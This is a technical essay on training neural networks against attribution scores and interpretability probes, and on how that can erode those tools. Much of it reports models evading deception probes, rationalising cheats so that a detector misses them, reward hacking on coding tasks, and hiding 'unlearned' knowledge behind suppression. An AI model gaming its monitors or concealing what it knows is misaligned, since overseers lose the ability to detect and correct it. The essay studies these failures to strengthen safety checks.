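Putting the score in the loss creates much stronger pressure to lower it. Each training step then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the combined loss fastest, even if this lowers the score through a trick. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case because a score used as a reward determines how strongly training reinforces each answer, but no gradient passes through the score itself.

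People can also optimize a score without training on it, by keeping the runs that score highest. Suppose a score is the sum of the true quantity and an unrelated error, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 20 runs will score about 2.6 above the average, but only about 1.3 of that will come from the true quantity. This optimization is weak because it can select only from models that training happened to produce, but it gets stronger with more runs.

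### Lowering a score without changing the behaviour

Training can also lower a score through rescaling, which distorted comparisons between layers in an earlier example. Suppose a network multiplies two weights, a = 2 and b = 3, to give an output of 6, and the loss on a calibration example rises by 1 for each unit of output. The gradient for a is then 3, and its squared gradient is 9. Changing the weights to a = 20 and b = 0.3 leaves the output at 6, but the gradient for a falls to 0.3 and its squared gradient to 0.09. By this score, a is a hundredth as important as before, although setting it to zero would still remove the whole output.

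Gradient descent can produce this rescaling by itself. A penalty on the squared gradient for a is a penalty on b², so each step shrinks b. If fitting the rest of the training data requires the output to stay at 6, the ordinary loss raises a to compensate. Many parts of real networks can be rescaled in the same way. In an attention head, for example, multiplying the value matrix by ten and dividing the output matrix by ten leaves the head's output unchanged.

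Penalising both weights closes this loophole. The sum of their squared gradients is a² + b², which rises from 13 to about 400 under the same change and can't fall below 12 while the output is 6. The trick works only when the penalty leaves out weights that can compensate for the ones it covers.

Rescaling doesn't affect weight times gradient, which stays at 6 for both weights here. Cancellation is a bigger problem for this score. Suppose a unit contributes +6 to the output and training adds another that contributes −5. The output and the sum of the two scores both fall to 1, but the original unit still contributes 6. If later training halves the new unit's contribution, the output rises to 3.5.

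Adding up absolute scores would reveal the cancellation, because that total rises from 6 to 11. But even an absolute score can be close to zero for a unit that still contributes, if the unit's gradient is close to zero. The attention head described earlier, which puts nearly all its attention on one position, is an example. A penalty on weight times gradient could therefore push training towards units like this rather than units that have stopped contributing.

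### Spurious unlearning neurons

Cancellation seems to happen in practice when models unlearn. Yang, Kim and colleagues (*Erase or Hide?*, 2025) scored neurons by multiplying each neuron's signal by the gradient of the probability of the correct answer. A positive score means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means the neuron suppresses it. They computed the scores before and after unlearning and measured how much the positive scores had shrunk and the negative ones had grown.

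If unlearning erased the knowledge, the main change should be a fall in the positive scores. For most of the methods the researchers tested, the negative scores changed much more than the positive ones. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons" because they suppress an answer the model still holds. With gradient difference, the suppression appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which positions to read from.

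Their remedy, SSIUU, adds an attribution penalty to gradient difference:

penalty = λ × sum over weights with negative scores of (score now − score at the previous step)²

The penalty uses scores for weights instead of neurons because they are faster to compute. Each score is the weight multiplied by its gradient. Training against the score requires second derivatives because the score contains a gradient, but a standard shortcut avoids computing the full matrix of them, so the extra computation is of the same order as computing an ordinary gradient.

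Yang and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was gone by retraining each model and measuring how much it recovered. The main experiment removed facts about celebrities from a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. In one kind of retraining, they used 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested the model on the rest. In another, they used 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten facts after retraining, taking the worst result over several learning rates. Accuracy on other facts was 89.2% before unlearning.

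| Method | Other facts, after unlearning | Forgotten facts, after retraining on 10% | After retraining on 30% | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU (scrambles internal signals) | 77.8% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| KLUE (trains only located neurons) | 81.7% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% |
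| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Adding the penalty to gradient difference cut the share of facts recovered from about half to about a seventh, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. KLUE restricts gradient difference to 10% of the feed-forward neurons, selected by score. Recovery was slightly higher than without that restriction, so choosing which neurons to train evidently doesn't stop training from hiding knowledge in them.

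Some of the smaller differences mean little. The forget set has only about 33 questions, so SSIUU's lead over NPO after retraining on 10% of the facts is roughly one question. Each question has three options, so a model that guessed would get about a third right. None of the results after training on ordinary instructions is above that level, so there is no clear evidence that this training restored any forgotten knowledge in this model. It did restore some in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, at least when the unlearning method was gradient ascent. Accuracy there reached 63.6%, compared with 13.0% for SSIUU.

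On TOFU, which tests knowledge of invented authors, responses were scored by their overlap with the correct answer. Answers to the wrong questions would score 19.7%. Retraining on 10% of the forgotten material raised overlap to 31.8% with SSIUU and 45.4% with gradient difference, so SSIUU had also hidden some knowledge rather than removing it. After retraining on ordinary instructions instead, both methods scored about 21%.

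The penalty also barely penalizes slow suppression, because it compares each score with its value one step earlier, not with its value before unlearning. If a negative score grows by 1 in a single step, the penalty is λ. If it grows by 0.01 in each of 100 steps, the penalties add up to only 0.01λ. The penalty's strength, λ, also needs careful tuning. With λ at 0.0001, the model remained highly vulnerable to retraining on forgotten facts, and at 0.01 it began to lose facts it should have kept.

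Still, putting a score in the loss helps here. The ordinary forget loss already trains the model to look as if it has forgotten, and the penalty blocks one way of doing that without actually forgetting. The retraining test is good evidence because the penalty never used it. The SSIUU model's attribution scores also barely changed under retraining, with a correlation of 0.99 before and after, but this is weaker evidence because training had stabilised those same scores. The paper doesn't include a run that applies the same penalty to randomly chosen weights, which would show whether the benefit came from restraining suppression in particular.

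### Penalties on explanations

Researchers have trained on input attribution for much longer than on parameter attribution. In explanation regularisation, people mark the words or image regions that justify the right answer, and the loss penalises a model whose attributions don't match. Researchers hope the model will learn to rely on those parts of the input and so cope better with unfamiliar data.

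Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether the model's reliance really changes. They trained a text classifier to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, applied the penalty to one attribution method's scores and measured the effect on other methods' scores. In some runs they simply added the penalty to the loss, and in others they forced it close to its minimum. The table shows how well each method's scores separated the marked words from the rest. Random scores would give 50.

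| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, same kind of text | F1, full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Last-layer attention, penalty added | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Last-layer attention, penalty forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Attention rollout, penalty added | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
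| Attention rollout, penalty forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

Penalising the attention weights in the last layer raised their score for similarity to humans from 35.6 to 78.6, while the scores for the other methods in the table barely changed. The model had rearranged its last layer but still used the same words as before in the layers below. Anyone who checked only last-layer attention would have concluded that the training had worked.

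Attention rollout combines the attention weights of every layer, which makes it harder to manipulate. Adding it to the loss had almost no effect, because reducing the penalty lowered accuracy and the researchers chose their settings by accuracy. When they forced the penalty down, all the methods showed that the model relied more on the marked words, but it classified both text like its training data and full film reviews less accurately.

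The models that did better on unfamiliar text did not rely more on the marked words than the others did. Ferreira and colleagues found that much of the average gain came from fewer bad runs. Adding almost any extra term to the loss may have this effect.

A control with random annotations can test whether supervising attributions teaches a model which parts of the input matter. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) studied models that answer questions about images, where earlier researchers had reported gains from this supervision. It cites a finding by Shrestha and colleagues that those gains persisted when the marked image regions were random. If random marks work as well as human ones, the model can't be learning which regions matter.

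Their own method, VISFIS, passes this test. It combines an attribution penalty with other requirements. The model must, for example, answer correctly when it sees only the marked regions and be unsure when it sees only the others. On computer-generated scenes with an unfamiliar mix of questions, VISFIS reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training and 33.3% for VISFIS with random marks. Five earlier methods reached between 35.4% and 38.3%, while hiding random regions during training, which uses no human marks, reached 39.1%.

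Ying and colleagues also found that attributions matching the regions people had marked were associated with correct predictions only if they were faithful, meaning that keeping or removing the highly ranked regions changed the model's confidence as it should. Among the most faithful attributions, the model was right about 90% of the time when they fully matched the human marks and about 12.5% of the time when they matched least. Among the unfaithful ones, matching the marks made essentially no difference. A penalty that improves the match while making the attributions less faithful therefore has no benefit.

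### Data attribution as an unlearning objective

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to unlearning, using data attribution. They train a classifier to estimate whose data a model's answer came from, freeze it, and use reinforcement learning to make answers less attributable to the owners who want their data removed. Unlike a loss that only makes the original answer less likely, this doesn't favour gibberish. In one example, the original answer had an attribution score of 0.9998, a string of repeated words 0.28, and an answer from a model that had never seen the data 0.006. They report a better balance of forgetting and usefulness than existing methods. But the classifier only approximates true data attribution, and its only input is the text, so it can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model has learned not to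 express.

### The dispute over interpretability in training

Attribution scores and probes are also among the few tools that might reveal problems that a model's outputs don't, such as deception. Training on them is therefore controversial. Byrnes (2026) quotes two warnings in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output.

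Training on the score causes two separate problems. The attribution tool becomes less accurate, as in the example where the squared gradient fell from 9 to 0.09. Developers also lose an independent check on the model. If a model was trained to get a low deception score, that score is weak evidence that it isn't deceptive, though the same score would be reassuring for a model that never trained on it.

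The interpretability company Goodfire argued for such training in February 2026. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to see what each training example would teach a model, then choosing what it learns. For example, ordinary training on a text that does arithmetic in the style of a pirate improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate. A developer could in principle keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate talk by comparing the gradient with directions inside the network that have known meanings.

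Goodfire accepts that crude versions fail. If learning a concept helps the model fit the data, removing the matching direction from each gradient works only until the model learns another way to represent that concept. The company says it has found changes to the training process that models have not yet got round, which it groups under the principle of "not fighting backprop". To preserve an independent check, it suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs fast tools, while a test before release can use slower, more thorough ones. Goodfire concedes that this separation would be less useful if all the tools relied on the same assumption about how networks represent things, as the most successful ones now do.

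### Evidence from training on probes

Goodfire's main evidence is an experiment on false statements. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model to detect claims it had probably made up. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and the scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning. These reward probes used signals from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text, so changes inside the model being trained could affect the reward only by changing what it wrote.

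With the probes running and the best of 32 corrections chosen each time, the full system made up 58% fewer claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself making up less. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, and 13 from the corrections fixing the claims they addressed. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model made up roughly 31% fewer claims than it did alone. The experiment is better evidence that a probe can keep working when used as a training reward than that training on it greatly improves a model. Goodfire reports that the probe kept working over billions of tokens and could still detect made-up claims from the trained model's own signals.

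*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, explains why using a score as a reward is safer than using it as a loss. The review cites *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues and notes that standard reinforcement learning never passes a gradient through the reward. This kind of training makes high-reward answers more likely, but it does not directly teach the model to produce the same answer with different internal signals.

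In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, some models still learned to write text that the probe failed to flag, for instance by describing a cheat as a sensible engineering decision. Stronger penalties for triggering the probe and for departing from the original model's way of writing made honest behaviour much more likely. The models' internal signals could also drift. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks where models could cheat by copying in the expected answer, the AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. This drift occurred even without a probe penalty, and adding one did not increase it. A new probe trained on that task still detected the cheating perfectly.

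Gupta and Jenner, whose work the review also describes, got a less reassuring result when they rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so the internal signals must have changed as well. The probes in *Features as Rewards* may have kept working because a model that makes up facts can instead admit that it doesn't know, whereas Gupta and Jenner's models could earn the reward only by evading the probe.

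Supporters of more research argue that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that developers already optimise such stand-ins based on a model's outputs. They say experiments can settle whether internal signals are a worse target, and that people need the answer before deciding whether to use the method on the most capable models. Critics worry that companies would adopt the technique for its benefits before the question is settled, and make their own safety checks unreliable.

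One open question is whether to refit the probe during training or keep it fixed. Regular refitting could block each new way of evading the probe, or it could continue to train the model against detection until no probe works. With a fixed probe, a new one may be more likely to work after training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, refitting made little difference to how honest the models were.

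### When the loop does not close

Byrnes agrees with the warnings about language models but describes a kind of system they apply to less directly, using human compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds. Yet this doesn't simply train people to hide their beliefs from the reward.

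Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs to fit what happens and desires in response to rewards. A tool that reads beliefs can therefore feed into the reward without producing a gradient that makes the beliefs harder to read. A language model has no such division, since the same training signal updates all its weights.

Byrnes added in a correction on 13 February 2026 that the protection is incomplete even with the division. If a system already has a plan for deceiving people that doesn't trigger the detector, or comes across one by chance, the reward will reinforce that plan even though it didn't create it.

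A comment on the essay suggests that gradient routing might confine updates from an interpretability reward to the weights responsible for desires, although the commenter doubts that such weights necessarily exist. Freezing every layer up to the one a probe reads, such as layer 10, would meet part of Byrnes's condition without having to find those weights. The probe's reading of any given text then cannot change during training. This gives the same protection as running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and has the same weakness, because the later layers can still learn to produce text that the probe misreads.

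### Which arguments apply to choosing weights

The warning about optimising against a tool hardly applies to a static mask, because the mask gives training no way to lower the score. Losing an independent check is a more realistic concern. A researcher who freezes the weights with the highest safety scores, then reports that the safety score is unchanged, has mostly measured the effect of freezing them. Publishing the best of ten scoring formulas is also a form of selection, so the final comparison needs a test that was not used to choose the formula.

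Goodfire's point about removing directions from the gradient also applies to masks, which block some changes and leave others open. If the training data reward a behaviour, the trainable weights can usually produce it. This fits the finding that frozen safety layers protected models much less when the training data included many harmful examples. Blocking should be more reliable when the new task doesn't need the blocked change. Learning mathematics, for instance, doesn't require a model to comply with harmful requests, so training puts little pressure on the trainable weights to produce that behaviour.

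When a mask is recomputed during training, the main risk is drift, where the scores become less accurate as the model changes. This can happen even if nothing in training optimizes against the scores. For example, if the deception probes that fell to chance had been used to choose which weights to freeze, each update to the mask would have frozen the wrong ones. The full warning about optimizing a score applies to methods like SSIUU, which need the strongest checks because they train on the score itself.

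### Checks that training has not already used

A held-out attribution method is useful if it fails in different ways from the one used in training. Deleting a weight exposes the rescaling trick, since setting a to zero removes the whole output whether a is 2 or 20. It also exposes cancellation, because removing the unit that contributes −5 brings the output back to 6. Another gradient score might fail in the same ways as the original. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* makes this a general condition for training on internal signals, requiring that some measures uncorrelated with the training signal remain for validation. Those measures also must not be used to decide which runs to keep, or they will gradually become training signals themselves.

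Behavioural tests need to use a different format from training, as the multiple-choice questions did in the sports-facts experiments. Such tests detect knowledge that a model can still express in another format, but they can't rule out knowledge that it suppresses in every format tried.

Retraining tests can reveal that kind of suppression, as they did for spurious unlearning neurons, and LACUNA used one on its planted personal details. The training examples should not contain the answers being tested, and the test should cover several learning rates, since a rate that is too low may recover nothing and one that is too high may damage the model. Retraining on some facts about a person can also make others easier to guess, so the best baseline is a model that never learned the material and receives the same retraining. If the unlearned model recovers the facts no better than this baseline,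 there is little sign that hidden knowledge remains.
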